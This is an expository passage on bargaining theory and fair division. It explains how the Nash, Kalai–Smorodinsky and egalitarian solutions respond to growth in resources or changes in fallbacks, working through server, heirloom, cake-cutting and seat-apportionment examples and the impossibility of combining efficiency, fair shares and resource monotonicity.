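Interim improvement also conflicts with scale invariance, provided that the rule ignores agreements below the fallback. Consider the triangle x + y ≤ 1 and the larger triangle x/2 + y ≤ 1. Suppose a scale-invariant rule selects (s₁, s₂) in the first. The second is the first with agent 1's utility doubled, so the rule selects (2s₁, s₂) there. Above any fallback, what remains of each triangle is a smaller copy of it, so the outcome stays the same only if the fallback lies on the line from (0, 0) to that outcome. The two lines have different slopes, so no fallback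 that is better for both agents lies on both. (Rachmilevitch's own proof uses a square and a rectangle, but the Nash solution passes that test, since it selects the corner from any fallback.)

### When growth improves one agent's outside option

Growth can also move the disagreement point in favour of one agent. Suppose two agents can share a total utility of 1, so that x + y ≤ 1, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution is (0.5, 0.5). If agent 1 then finds an alternative worth 0.4 to her, the disagreement point moves to (0.4, 0). The agents split the remaining 0.6 equally, so the outcome is (0.7, 0.3). Agent 1 never uses her alternative, but having it raises her utility by 0.2 and lowers agent 2's by the same amount. She would give up almost 0.2 to obtain it, although it adds nothing to what the two can share.

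Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied how rules respond to changes in the disagreement point. Disagreement-point monotonicity requires that an agent not lose when his own disagreement utility rises while the feasible set S and the other agents' disagreement utilities stay the same. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson also introduced a strong version, which also requires that no other agent gain.

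The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all satisfy the basic axiom:

- A better fallback for agent 1 makes her gain smaller at every agreement, so any further improvement is a larger percentage of it. The Nash product therefore favours moving the agreement towards her.
- For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the line to the ideal point now starts further to the right, and agent 2's ideal utility is the same or lower. The line runs beneath the old one and meets the frontier at a point that is no worse for agent 1.
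- For the egalitarian solution, the line of equal gains shifts to the right, with the same effect.

With two agents and a Pareto optimal rule, the strong version adds nothing, because a move along the frontier cannot benefit both agents. With three agents, the Nash solution can violate it. Suppose that agents 1 and 3 want the same thing and agent 2 wants the opposite, so that if agent 2 gets y, the others can each get 1 − y. With disagreement point (0, 0, 0), the Nash solution is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). If agent 1's disagreement utility rises to 0.4, the solution moves to (0.76, 0.24, 0.76). Agent 3 gains even though only agent 1's disagreement utility has risen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the strong version in other three-agent problems.

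The egalitarian and other proportional solutions satisfy the strong version, but this example makes that version look less attractive. The egalitarian solution moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). Agent 3 loses 0.2, although he could have 0.7 without making anyone else worse off.

A stricter axiom requires an agent's utility to rise whenever his disagreement utility rises. Rachmilevitch's *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that, for two agents, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this axiom together with contraction independence and other standard requirements. The Nash solution violates the axiom because it can stay at a corner of the frontier when an agent's disagreement utility rises. In S, for example, it stays at (¾, ¾) when agent 1's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 0.1.

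The strict axiom poorly describes how people bargain. Navarro and Veszteg's laboratory subjects often split earnings equally even when their fallbacks were very different.

### What decides who gains

When Ben hears about the concert, he needs to know more than the value of the new options and which rule applies. Before the concert, he gets 2. The table shows what Anna and Ben get afterwards in three situations, including one where Anna is willing to go to the concert alone, which would give her 3.

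| Situation | Disagreement point | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Egalitarian solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier agreement binds, and Anna won't go alone | (0, 0) | (5.5, 1.65) | (4.13, 2.06) | (2.54, 2.54) |
| The coin toss is binding | (2, 2) | (3.17, 2.35) | (3.17, 2.35) | (2.54, 2.54) |
| No earlier agreement binds, and Anna would go alone | (3, 0) | (6, 1.5) | (5.18, 1.75) | (4.85, 1.85) |

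If Anna would go alone, Ben loses under all three rules. This doesn't contradict the strong monotonicity of the egalitarian solution, which applies only to growth that leaves the disagreement point fixed. The egalitarian solution gives Anna and Ben equal gains, but she starts from 3 and he starts from nothing, so he ends up with 3 less than she does.

The outcome also depends on what Ben can block. If he can only refuse to go with Anna, refusing leads to whichever disagreement point applies. If he can stop the concert from taking place at all, refusing returns them to the old problem, in which they would agree on the coin toss. His veto then protects him as well as a binding contract would, because he will not allow the concert unless he gets at least 2.

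A contract protects him only if Anna cannot withdraw from it. If she can, the coin toss is not binding, and what she could get on her own determines how much he keeps.

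## When the stock of goods grows

Ben lost from the concert because it enlarged the feasible set much more on Anna's side than on his. A larger stock of goods can enlarge the set only in certain ways, and for some preferences this restriction ensures that no one loses, even under the Nash solution. For other preferences someone can still lose, and much depends on whether the goods are complements or substitutes.

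### More processors on a shared server

In another of Moulin's examples, Alice and Bob run tasks on one server. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 units of processor. Each of Bob's needs 2 units of memory and 1 of processor. An agent's utility is the number of tasks they run, including fractions of a task.

The server starts with 12 units of each resource. If Alice runs a tasks and Bob runs b, the memory constraint is a + 2b ≤ 12 and the processor constraint is 2a + b ≤ 12. The feasible set has corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 6). It is symmetric, and (4, 4) gives the highest total number of tasks, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions and the rule that maximises the sum of utilities all give each agent 4 tasks.

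Adding 12 units of processor changes the processor limit to 2a + b ≤ 24, which every allocation within the memory limit satisfies. The feasible set is now the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6), and the rules no longer choose the same point. The table also shows the results for intermediate amounts of processor, with tasks listed in the order (Alice, Bob).

| Units of processor | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Sum of utilities | Egalitarian solution |
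|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| 15 | (6, 3) | (4.62, 3.69) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| 18 | (6, 3) | (5.14, 3.43) | (8, 2) | (4, 4) |
| 24 | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (12, 0) | (4, 4) |

Once memory is the only limit, the Nash solution maximises a(12 − a)/2, which gives a = 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where the line from the origin to the new ideal point, (12, 6), crosses the frontier. This is the frontier's midpoint, (6, 3). The sum of utilities is highest when Alice has all the memory, because the memory for one of Bob's tasks is enough for two of hers.

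Under the Nash solution, Bob loses a third of a task with each of the first three extra processors, and further processors have no effect.

Individual monotonicity protects Alice from a loss, because Bob's ideal utility is still 6. It does not protect Bob, who is the one at risk, because Alice's ideal utility doubles from 6 to 12.

The egalitarian solution keeps Bob at 4 tasks and leaves all 12 new units unused. The allocation is still Pareto optimal, since Alice can run more tasks only if Bob gives up memory. But Alice runs only 4 tasks, while half of the hardware would let her run 6.

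### One good

The server has two goods. If it had only one, having more of that good could not hurt either agent under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as Youngsub Chun and William Thomson proved in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*.

For the Nash solution the proof works with any number of agents. Let agent i get utility uᵢ(xᵢ) from xᵢ units of the good, where uᵢ is increasing and concave and uᵢ(0) = 0. Concave means that each further unit adds no more than the one before. Maximising the product of the utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. At the maximum, moving a little of the good from one agent to another cannot raise this sum, so the ratio

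uᵢ′(xᵢ) / uᵢ(xᵢ)

is the same for every agent. It is the percentage by which a little more of the good would raise that agent's utility. When an agent gets more of the good, the numerator doesn't rise and the denominator does, so the ratio falls.

Suppose that the stock grows and some agent ends up with less than before. His ratio has then risen. The others must share more than before, so at least one of them has gained, and that agent's ratio has fallen. But the two ratios were equal before the growth and have to be equal after it. So no agent can end up with less. (If a utility function has kinks, the ratio can take a range of values at a kink, and the same argument goes through.)

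The same reasoning applies when the stock is fixed and a new agent arrives. The newcomer takes some of the good, the ratio rises for everyone else, and they all receive less. Chun and Thomson likewise found that, with one good, the Nash solution makes all of the original agents share the burden.

Concavity matters more for some rules than for others. Suppose Alice has increasing returns, with utility x² from x units, while Bob's utility is 3x. If the rule maximises the sum of utilities, Bob gets everything when there are 2 units, because they are worth 6 to him and 4 to Alice. When there are 4 units, Alice gets everything, because they are worth 16 to her and 12 to Bob, so Bob's utility falls from 6 to 0. Maximising the product of utilities instead gives Alice two thirds of the stock whatever its size, so both agents gain from growth.

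For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with two agents, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the stock grows by Δ and agent 2 gets less than before, so agent 1 gets more than Δ extra. Because of diminishing returns, adding Δ units to agent 1's old share raises her utility by at least as much as adding them to the whole old stock would. Her utility therefore rises by at least as much as her ideal utility does, and the fraction she receives of her ideal cannot fall. Agent 2's fraction falls, because his utility has fallen and his ideal has not. This contradicts the rule, which requires the two fractions to be equal.

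This argument works only if agent 1 absorbs the whole increase, and with three agents she may have to share it. Let agents 1 and 2 each get 9 from their first unit and 1 from every further unit, and let agent 3 want only one unit, worth 1 to him. With a stock of 4, everyone gets 80% of their ideal utility, which takes 1.6 units each for agents 1 and 2 and 0.8 for agent 3. With a stock of 14, everyone gets two thirds, so agent 3's share falls to 0.67 and he loses a sixth of his utility.

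Chun and Thomson also found that the solution of Micha Perles and Michael Maschler can hurt one of two agents dividing a single good when the amount of the good grows. In that solution, two points move towards each other from opposite ends of the frontier. Each point takes √(g × l) units of time to cross a straight stretch on which one agent gains g and the other loses l, and the agreement is where the points meet.

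The Perles–Maschler solution can give an agent less when the stock grows. This happens if agent 1 wants at most 4 units, each worth 1 to her, while agent 2 gets 9 from his first unit and 1 from each further one. With 4 units, the frontier runs from (0, 12) to (3, 9) and then to (4, 0). The two points that move in from its ends each take 3 units of time to cross their stretch, so they meet at (3, 9). With 5 units, the frontier is a single stretch from (0, 13) to (4, 9), and the points meet halfway, at (2, 11). Agent 1's utility therefore falls from 3 to 2.

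| Rule | Utilities with 4 units | Utilities with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (3, 9) | (4, 9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | (3, 9) | (3.06, 9.94) |
| Perles–Maschler solution | (3, 9) | (2, 11) |

Agent 1 loses a third of her utility because the fifth unit removes the steep part of the frontier, where a small gain for her meant a large loss for agent 2. That part had kept the meeting point on her side.

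### Complements and substitutes

We can see why a second good changes things by using a market to divide the server's resources. Alice and Bob each get 12 tokens, prices adjust until the demand for each resource matches the supply, and any resource left over is free. This is the equal-income market rule. If every agent's utility doubles when his bundle doubles, the outcome is the Nash solution. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) builds on this equivalence, which was already over 50 years old at the time.

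At the start there are 24 tokens and 24 units of hardware, and each unit costs 1 token. A task costs 3 tokens for either agent, so each runs 4. Alice spends 4 tokens on memory and 8 on processors, and Bob does the reverse. The new processors bring the supply above what the agents can use, so the price of a processor falls to zero. Alice now has 8 spare tokens, and the only thing worth buying is memory. Its price doubles to 2 tokens and each agent buys 6 units, enough for 6 of Alice's tasks but only 3 of Bob's. Bob runs fewer tasks than before because free processors led Alice to buy more memory, which he needs most.

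Economists call goods that work together like this complements. Now suppose that Alice and Bob can trade memory off against processors, so that Alice's utility from m units of memory and c units of processor is m^⅓c^⅔, and Bob's is m^⅔c^⅓. Alice then always spends a third of her tokens on memory, and Bob always spends two thirds of his. As before, Alice starts with 4 units of memory and 8 of processor, and Bob with 8 and 4. When the processors double, Alice gets 4 and 16, and Bob gets 8 and 8. Alice spends no more on memory than she did before, so Bob keeps all of his. His utility rises by 26% and hers by 59%.

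These preferences are a borderline case of a general condition. Goods are gross substitutes if a fall in the price of one never makes an agent buy more of another. Goods are normal if an agent with a bigger budget buys more of each. Thomson reports that when both conditions hold, the equal-income market rule is resource monotonic, a result that he and Moulin derived in 1988 from work by Victor Polterovich and V. Spivak.

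Nobody is worse off when the stock grows, because no price can rise. Suppose that every budget stays at 12 tokens and some prices do rise. Let good j be the one whose price rises by the largest factor, r. We can get from the old prices to the new ones in two steps. The first step raises every price by the factor r, which has the same effect as dividing every budget by r, so everyone buys less of good j. The second step lowers the other prices to their new levels and leaves the price of j alone. Since the goods are gross substitutes, nobody buys more of j than after the first step. Demand for j is now below the old stock, and the new stock is at least as large, so some of j stays unsold. A good with unsold units is free, which contradicts the assumption that its price rose. So every price stays the same or falls, and everyone can still afford his old bundle.

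On the server, the second step fails. When processors get cheaper, Alice buys more memory.

Thomson notes that the known impossibility proofs for this model use preferences close to perfect complements, like Alice's and Bob's. So the harm to expect in practice depends on what people are dividing. Memory and processors are an unusually bad case, because no amount of one can replace the other.

Heirlooms may be a better example. Bogomolnaia and Moulin studied additive utilities, where a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. Websites that help families and couples divide property, such as Spliddit and Adjusted Winner, ask each user to spread 100 points over the items and treat the points as additive utilities. Bogomolnaia and Moulin argue that most people can't form anything more complicated, since they can't rank every possible bundle of ten objects. That is a good reason to use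 the point system, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are additive. For example, someone who gives 10 points to each of two matching chairs may care little for one chair alone.

Under additive utilities the goods are perfect substitutes, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that the equal-income market rule, and so the Nash solution, never makes anyone worse off when goods are added. They also showed that another rule, which they call the Egalitarian rule, can make agents worse off. This rule equalises each agent's utility as a fraction of what he would get from the whole stock, so it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with Imai's extension for cases where equal fractions would waste something.

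Their example needs three agents. Suppose three siblings divide three heirlooms. Each values a different one at 3 and the others at 1, so each takes their favourite and gets 3 out of a possible 5. Then a fourth heirloom turns up, worth 4 to the second and third siblings and nothing to the first. Under the market rule, each sibling keeps their favourite and the second and third split the new heirloom, so the utilities become 3, 5 and 5. The whole estate is now worth 9 to the second and third siblings, so they get 5/9 of their maximum while the first gets 3/5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises these fractions by giving about 7% of the first sibling's favourite to the other two. Adding the fourth heirloom therefore lowers her utility from 3 to 2.80.

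In 1992, Moulin proposed a third way to divide the goods, for agents who can pay one another. His rule gives each agent the Shapley value of the game in which a coalition's worth is what it could get with the entire stock to itself. With two agents, each gets the average of what he could get alone with the entire stock and what he adds by joining the other. Moulin proved that nobody loses under this rule when the stock grows, as long as the goods are substitutes for every coalition, meaning that more of any good never raises the value of an extra unit of another. Thomson adds that if there are at most two goods besides money, it is enough for them to be substitutes, with diminishing returns, for each agent.

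For example, suppose that one camera is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob. Alice could get 8 alone, and joining Bob would raise the total from 4 to 8, so her share is the average of 8 and 4, which is 6. Bob could get 4 alone but would add nothing by joining Alice, so his share is 2. Alice therefore keeps the camera and pays Bob 2. If a second, identical camera arrives and neither has any use for two, the shares rise to 8 and 4.

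Complements bring the problem back here too. Suppose the camera is worth 6 to Alice but worthless to Bob without a special lens. With the lens, the two items are worth 12 to him, and Alice has no use for the lens. Before the lens arrives, only Alice can use the camera, so her share is 6 and Bob's is 0. Afterwards, Alice could still get 6 alone, but she adds nothing to what Bob can get, so her share falls to 3. Bob takes both items and pays her 3.

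### Dividing a cake

In fair division, a cake is a single resource whose parts differ, such as land or broadcasting time. An agent's utility is usually the sum of the values of the slices he gets, so slices are perfect substitutes. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, proved that the Nash solution is also resource monotonic in this setting. They also studied rules that maximise the sum of w(utility) over all agents, where w is an increasing function, and proved that such a rule is resource monotonic if and only if w is concave. The Nash solution uses the logarithm as w, and the sum-of-utilities rule uses utility itself.

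For two agents, a proof by contradiction shows that the Nash solution is resource-monotonic. Suppose that the cake grows and Bob ends up with less utility than before. Then Alice must now hold some slice that used to be Bob's, and her utility must have risen, or the old division would have been better. In the old division, any thin piece of that slice added at least as much to the sum of log utilities with Bob as it would have with Alice. Since Bob now has less utility and Alice has more, the piece would add more with Bob than it does with Alice. Giving it back to him would raise the sum, so the new division was not optimal, a contradiction. With more agents, the proof requires tracing slices from one holder to the next.

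The proof depends on a slice being worth the same to Alice whatever else she has, but a unit of memory on the server is worth more to her once processors are plentiful.

A convex w favours inequality, so growth can make someone worse off. Suppose the rule maximises the sum of squared utilities. Alice and Bob each have a private slice worth 1 that the other doesn't want, and a third slice is worth 1.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Giving the third slice to Alice yields 2.1² + 1² = 5.41, and giving it to Bob yields 1² + 2² = 5, so Alice gets it. Now the cake grows by a slice worth 1 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Giving the third slice to Alice yields 2.1² + 2² = 8.41, and giving it to Bob yields 1² + 3² = 10, so Bob gets it and Alice's utility drops from 2.1 to 1.

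Besides a concave w, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai asked for proportionality, which means that each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the cake's value by his own measure. The sum-of-utilities rule isn't proportional, since it gives the whole cake to an agent who values every slice a little more than the others do. Rescaling everyone's utility so that the cake is always worth 1 doesn't help, because the scales then change whenever the cake grows, as they did for the siblings. Rescaling doesn't affect the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of utilities, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that it is the only rule of this type that is both proportional and resource monotonic.

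Cut-and-choose, the oldest method, is not monotonic. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a stretch of river bank that runs from 0 to 5. Land gets steadily more valuable to Alice towards the east, and Bob cares mostly about the land close to 3.5. Alice cuts the bank at 3, into two parts that are worth the same to her, and Bob takes the eastern part, which is worth about 7.5 to him. When new land extends the bank to 6, Alice's halfway point moves to just past 3.65. The cut is now east of Bob's favourite spot, so he takes the western part, which is worth only a little over 6 to him.

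A small change makes cut-and-choose resource-monotonic for two people. Each marks the point that splits the land into two parts of equal value to them, and the person whose mark is closer to the growing end cuts there. On the original river bank, Bob cuts near 3.5 and gets a half worth about 4.4 to him. After the extension, Alice cuts and Bob gets the western part, worth just over 6 to him. Both now gain from the new land, though Bob's original share is worth much less to him than when Alice cut.

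All of this assumes that a share can consist of scattered pieces. In *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017), agents can use only one connected piece, so a share is worth no more than its best connected part. Resource monotonicity then conflicts with the combination of proportionality and Pareto optimality. A plausible reason is that connectedness makes neighbouring slices complements, since a strip of land next to your own is worth more to you than the same strip a kilometre away.

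### Objects that cannot be split

Indivisible objects bring the problem back even when utilities are additive. Suppose that Alice values three objects at 5, 2 and 4, and Bob values them at 3, 2 and 0. With only the first two objects, the product of utilities is highest when Alice gets the first and Bob the second, which gives 5 × 2 = 10. When the third object arrives, there are three serious candidates:

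| Alice gets | Bob gets | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects 1 and 3 | Object 2 | (9, 2) | 18 |
| Objects 2 and 3 | Object 1 | (6, 3) | 18 |
| Object 3 | Objects 1 and 2 | (4, 5) | 20 |

The last one wins, and Alice falls from 5 to 4 because of an object that only she wants.

If the agents could split the objects, for example by sharing them over time, both would gain from the third object. With two objects, the Nash solution would give Alice five sixths of object 1 and Bob the rest, for utilities of 4.17 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob. After the third object arrives, Alice would keep only 13/30 of object 1, and the utilities would rise to 6.17 and 3.7. The third object makes Alice richer, so it makes sense for her to compensate Bob, but the right amount is about half of object 1. When she must hand over all of it or none, the best whole-object allocation gives Bob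 too much.

Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, give a similar example in which both agents want every object. One agent values four objects at 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the other values them at 2, 2, 1 and 1. When the fourth object arrives, the first agent's value under the product-maximising allocation falls from 5 to 4. The three researchers call the failure surprising because the same rule behaves well on a cake. They also show that the adjusted winner procedure, which one of the websites for dividing property uses, is not resource monotonic for indivisible objects.

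Adding identical objects can also leave a recipient with fewer of them, as the United States found when it allocated seats in the House of Representatives. Alexander Hamilton's method gives each state its exact proportional share rounded down, then hands out the remaining seats in order of the largest fractions left over. Suppose three states have 6, 6 and 2 million people. With 10 seats, their exact shares are 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43. Rounding down leaves one seat over, which goes to the small state, so the result is 4, 4 and 2. With 11 seats, the shares are 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, the two spare seats go to the large states, and the result is 5, 5 and 1. The small state's loss of a seat when the House grows is called the Alabama paradox, and anomalies of this kind pushed legislators to change the method. The current method avoids them but can give a state a number of seats that is not its exact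 share rounded up or down. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai read this history as evidence that monotonicity matters to people as much as proportionality does, though the legislators were not impartial, since their own seats were at stake.

Taking turns avoids all of this. Let the agents pick objects one at a time in a fixed order, each taking the best of what remains, and when a new object arrives, keep the order and add one turn at the end. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that nobody then loses. Compare the objects available at each turn with and without the new object. At the first turn, the set with the new object contains the other set. Whenever that is true at one turn, it is also true at the next:

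- If the agent takes something that was not available at this turn before, nothing from the old set has gone.
- If the agent takes something from the old set, it was the best choice in the larger set, so it was also the best choice in the smaller one. He took the same object before, and both sets lose it.

So at every turn each agent chooses from at least as much as before, and with additive utilities he ends up at least as well off. In the example, if Alice picks first, the utilities with two objects are (5, 2). With three, she gets objects 1 and 3, and the utilities become (9, 2). If Bob picks first, the utilities rise from (2, 3) to (4, 5).

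The picking order can favour some agents over others. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind parties dividing up the ministries in a coalition government. Denmark and Northern Ireland have used picking sequences for this. A party with more votes gets more turns, or earlier ones. Any method that always gives the next turn to the party with the fewest picks relative to its votes is resource monotonic, because an extra ministry only adds a turn at the end.

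Changing the picking order can hurt a party even when it has won more votes. In one of their examples, three parties pick five ministries in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. Party 1 values them at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 0, and gets 25. If it wins more votes and the order becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, it gets only 19. It now uses its second pick on the ministry that party 2 wanted most, so party 2 takes the one that party 1 would have picked last, and party 1's last pick is worth 0. A party can therefore lose by winning more votes even under a rule where no party loses when ministries are added. Under the product-maximising rule weighted by votes, a party never loses by winning more votes, but it can lose when there are more ministries to share.

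Picking in turns can also waste value, since each agent's picks depend only on how they rank the objects and not on how strongly they want them. Suppose that both agents rank six objects in the same order. The first values them at 100, 99, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the second at 100, 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95. If they take turns and the first agent starts, they get 104 and 291. If the first agent got the top two objects and the second agent got the other four, they would have 199 and 386.

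Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no rule for indivisible objects that is resource monotonic, Pareto optimal and nearly envy-free, meaning that no agent would prefer another's bundle once one object is removed from it. The product-maximising rule is Pareto optimal and nearly envy-free but not resource monotonic. Taking turns in a regular cycle is resource monotonic and nearly envy-free but can leave both agents far worse off than necessary, as in the six-object example.

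## Why fair shares and gains for everyone conflict

On the server, Bob lost under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions when processors arrived, and the egalitarian solution protected him only by giving Alice fewer tasks than half of the hardware would allow. A cleverer rule could not have avoided this choice. Moulin and Thomson (1988) proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* that no rule for dividing several goods satisfies all of the following:

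- Pareto optimality
- resource monotonicity
- the equal-division guarantee, under which every agent does at least as well as with an equal share of every good

They also proved that the conflict remains if no-domination replaces the equal-division guarantee. No-domination requires that no agent get more of every good than another agent.

The equal-income market rule is Pareto optimal and passes both tests of fairness. Everyone can afford an equal share of the stock, and because all budgets are equal, nobody can afford more of every good than another agent gets. The rule must therefore fail resource monotonicity for some preferences.

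### The proof on the server

Suppose a rule meets all three requirements. The server has 12 units of memory and 12 of processor. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 of processor, and each of Bob's needs 2 of memory and 1 of processor.

Suppose the supply of processor grows by 12 units. An equal share is now 6 units of memory and 12 of processor, which is enough for 6 of Alice's tasks or 3 of Bob's. The guarantee therefore gives Alice at least 6 tasks. These use at least 6 units of memory, and the rest is enough for at most 3 of Bob's tasks, so the rule must select (6, 3). Since nobody loses when resources grow, Bob had at most 3 tasks before the increase.

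If 12 units of memory are added to the original server instead, the rule must select (3, 6) by the same argument, so Alice also had at most 3 tasks on the original server.

The rule therefore lets each agent run at most 3 tasks on the original server. But they could run 4 each, so the rule is not Pareto optimal.

The two expansions are alternatives, and a rule must satisfy resource monotonicity under either one. Any Pareto optimal choice on the original server gives at least one agent more than 3 tasks. If that agent is Bob, he is worse off when processors are added, and if it is Alice, she is worse off when memory is added.

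The proof uses the guarantee only on the two larger servers, where equal division is efficient. Maniquet and Sprumont (2000), in *On resource monotonicity in the fair division problem*, showed that the impossibility holds in general even if a rule is required only to include equal division among its recommendations whenever equal division is efficient. This condition is hard to object to, since nobody could gain from a different division without someone else losing.

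Few goods are as strictly complementary as Alice's memory and processors, but the proof has room to spare, because it caps each agent at 3 tasks when 4 are possible. Suppose that Alice's utility from m units of memory and c of processor is

(m⁻⁴ + (c/2)⁻⁴)^(−1/4),

and Bob's is the same with memory and processors swapped. This is a smoothed version of the number of tasks, in which an extra processor always helps a little. With the extra processors, an equal share is worth 5.05 to Alice, and if she gets at least that much, Bob can get at most 3.35. With extra memory, Alice can get at most 3.35. Yet the original stock could give both of them 3.40, so the contradiction stands.

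If we replace the exponents −4 and −¼ with −2 and −½, the resources substitute for each other more easily and the argument no longer works. Half of the stock, including the extra processors, is now worth 2.91 to Bob, while the efficient division that treats both agents alike gives him 2.88 from the original stock. So he can gain from the processors without leaving Alice with less than her guarantee.

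### When nobody may get more of everything

With two agents, no-domination is weaker than the equal-division guarantee. If Alice had more of every good than Bob, he would have less than half of everything and would prefer equal division. But an allocation can satisfy no-domination and still violate the guarantee. When processors are plentiful, the egalitarian solution gives Alice 4 tasks instead of her guaranteed 6, yet neither agent dominates the other, because she has more processors and he has more memory.

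To prove the theorem for no-domination, we need spare processors to be slightly useful, so that efficiency determines who gets them. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give up the same tiny amount of memory for another processor when they have exactly two processors per unit of memory. With fewer processors per unit they would give up more memory, and with more they would give up less.

Now take an efficient division of 12 units of memory and 24 of processor. If Alice had more than two processors per unit of memory, Bob would have fewer than two, and both would gain if she swapped some processors for some of his memory. The same holds with the agents reversed, so each must have exactly two processors per unit of memory. Unless the two bundles are equal, one then contains more of both resources, which no-domination rules out. The resources must therefore be divided equally, which gives Alice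 about 6 tasks and Bob about 3. Equal numbers of tasks would now give Bob 8 units of memory and 16 of processor, twice as much of each as Alice.

If we make the mirror-image assumption for agents with two units of memory per processor, extra memory leads to roughly (3, 6). The rest of the proof is the same.

The theorem also covers envy-free rules, under which no agent prefers another agent's bundle to his own. If agents always want more of every good, an agent who got less of everything than another would envy that agent. So no rule can be efficient, envy-free and resource monotonic.

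A weaker form of monotonicity requires only that growth never leave an agent with less of every good than before. Bob's loss of a task under the Nash solution need not violate this requirement, because he lost memory but could have as many of the idle processors as he liked. Even so, Thomson reports that *On a Fundamental Conflict Between Equity and Efficiency* (Geanakoplos and Nalebuff, 1988) proves that no efficient and envy-free rule satisfies it. The proof uses economies with more than two agents.

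### Promising less than an equal share

Guaranteeing each agent less than an equal share, such as the utility he would get from a quarter of the stock, avoids the conflict only for some preferences. It works in the server example, where the egalitarian solution gives both agents at least as much utility as a third of the hardware would. For other preferences, even a tiny guarantee leads to a contradiction.

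Suppose each agent must do at least as well as it would with a tenth of the stock. Let each of Alice's tasks need 1 unit of memory and 19 of processor, let each of Bob's need 19 of memory and 1 of processor, and let the server have 20 units of each. If the server's processor capacity rises to 380 units, a tenth of the stock is 2 units of memory and 38 of processor, so Alice must be able to run at least 2 tasks. That leaves at most 18 units of memory for Bob, who can then run at most 18/19 of a task. Under resource monotonicity, the extra processor capacity can't make him worse off, so he ran at most 18/19 of a task before the increase. By the same argument, with memory rising to 380 units instead, Alice also ran at most 18/19 of a task before, although the original server could run a full task for each of them.

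In general, if the guaranteed fraction of the stock is s, this argument works whenever each task needs more than 1/s − 1 units of one resource for every unit of the other. Any difference between the agents' needs is enough when s = ½, but the ratio must exceed 99 to 1 when s = 1/100.

The margin is small for small guarantees, since 18/19 is only 5% below 1, while 3 tasks is 25% below 4. Smoothing the preferences can easily close a 5% gap. This fits Thomson's remark that the proofs for smaller guarantees need indifference curves closer to right angles, meaning goods closer to strict complements. A small guarantee is therefore still useful in practice, because fewer situations can break it.

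Thomson reports the same result for a weakened version of no-domination, in which no agent may receive less than some fixed percentage of what each other agent receives. Moulin showed in 1991 that guaranteeing agents a percentage of the stock, however small, also conflicts with Geanakoplos and Nalebuff's weak form of monotonicity. Efficient and resource monotonic rules exist for all preferences only when the percentage is zero.

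### Measuring welfare in copies of a bundle

The rules that escape the theorem resemble the egalitarian solution, but the arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's utility. The arbitrator chooses a reference bundle, such as one unit of memory and one of processor, and measures each agent's share by the number of copies of this bundle that the agent would find exactly as good. The arbitrator then selects the efficient allocation at which this number is the same for everyone.

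When the stock grows, the old allocation is still possible, so the common number of copies cannot fall and nobody loses. Whenever the stock changes, everybody gains or everybody loses, even if one good becomes scarcer and another more plentiful.

If the reference bundle is one unit of each resource, a copy of this bundle is worth half a task to each of Alice and Bob, so they always run equal numbers of tasks. The table, which lists tasks in the order (Alice, Bob), also shows the results for a reference bundle that suits Alice better and for one that always has the same proportions as the stock.

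| Memory and processor units | Equal division | Reference: 1 memory, 1 processor | Reference: 1 memory, 2 processor | Reference in proportion to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4.8, 2.4) | (4, 4) |
| 12 and 24 | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| 24 and 12 | (3, 6) | (4, 4) | (4.8, 2.4) | (3, 6) |

In the two columns with a fixed reference, neither agent loses when the stock grows. But if the reference is one unit of each resource, Alice gets 2 fewer tasks than the 6 an equal share would allow her when processors are plentiful, and Bob falls short by the same number when memory is plentiful. With the other fixed reference, Bob gets less than his equal share on two of the three servers.

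The sacrifice can be much larger. In the example with needs of 1 and 19, equal division of 20 units of memory and 380 of processor would let Alice run 10 tasks. The rule that uses one unit of each resource as the reference lets her run only 1.

The last column always meets the equal-division guarantee, because the agents can split the stock equally and the rule never gives anyone fewer copies than that split would. But the reference changes whenever the proportions of the stock change, and Bob falls from 4 tasks to 3 when processors are added. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method for sharing computing resources that gives the same outcome as this column. The method equalises users' shares of the resource each needs most relative to its supply. For users with fixed needs like Alice's and Bob's, this share equals the fraction of the whole stock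 that would serve the user equally well.

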